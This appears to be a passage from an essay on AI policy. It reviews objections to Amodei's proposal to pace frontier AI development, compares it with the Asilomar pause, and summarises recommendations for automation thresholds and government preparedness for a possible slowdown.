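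Opponents object for different reasons. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI chips, argued against Amodei's approach in 2025, saying that AI is safer when people develop it in the open. Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the race is dangerous but does not trust the company winning it to set the rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

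Asilomar worked partly because the scientists who paused were not giving up a market, and because their funder could enforce the rules. AI companies have no such funder, so a lasting slowdown would probably need governments, and the US government currently opposes one. Karpf's objection is also a reason for public rules, since a voluntary agreement would leave the companies to judge one another.

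Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but want the United States to be able to do it. They would set thresholds for how much AI research can be automated before the risks become severe. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They argue that this will be impossible without preparation now, including better information about automated research, more expertise in government and technology for verifying that rivals are keeping an agreement. Neustadt and Fineberg recommended the same separation of preparation from use after the 1976 swine flu programme, advising that the vaccine be made early and the decision to use it be made later.
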